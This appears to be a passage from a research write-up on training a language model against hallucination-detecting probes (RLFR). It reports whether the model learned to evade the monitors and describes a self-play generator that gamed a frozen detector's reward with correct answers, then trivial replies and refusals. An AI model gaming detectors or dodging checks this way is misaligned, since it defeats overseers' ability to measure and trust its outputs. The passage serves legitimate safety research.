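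The results show little sign of evasion. The monitoring probes caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% after, even though they were by then reading the trained model's hidden states. Without inserted corrections, the number of claims per answer barely changed (63.6 before and 63.4 after), and Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks held steady, though MMLU fell by two points. One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so errors it consistently misses wouldn't show up. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 examples by hand. They accept that longer training might still lead to evasion.

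Other experiments show that a weak reward can increase hallucination. In an earlier version of RLFR, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written verdicts as the reward, and the model hallucinated more. When Chen and colleagues rewarded general answer quality as rated by a language model, the share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

Freezing the detector isn't enough by itself either. Hallucination Self-Play, by Yang and colleagues, rewards a generator for writing hallucinations that a frozen detector misses. The generator first exploited this reward by writing correct answers. After the researchers blocked that, it produced trivial replies and refusals, so they had to add a penalty for those too. Because this generator was meant to fool the detector, its behavior shows what can happen under strong pressure, not what RLFR's reward would normally produce.

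A team that trains a model on a detector's output should test the model with human labels or a detector that wasn't used in training. It should also count the correct claims the model still makes, because a model can pass hallucination checks by making fewer claims.
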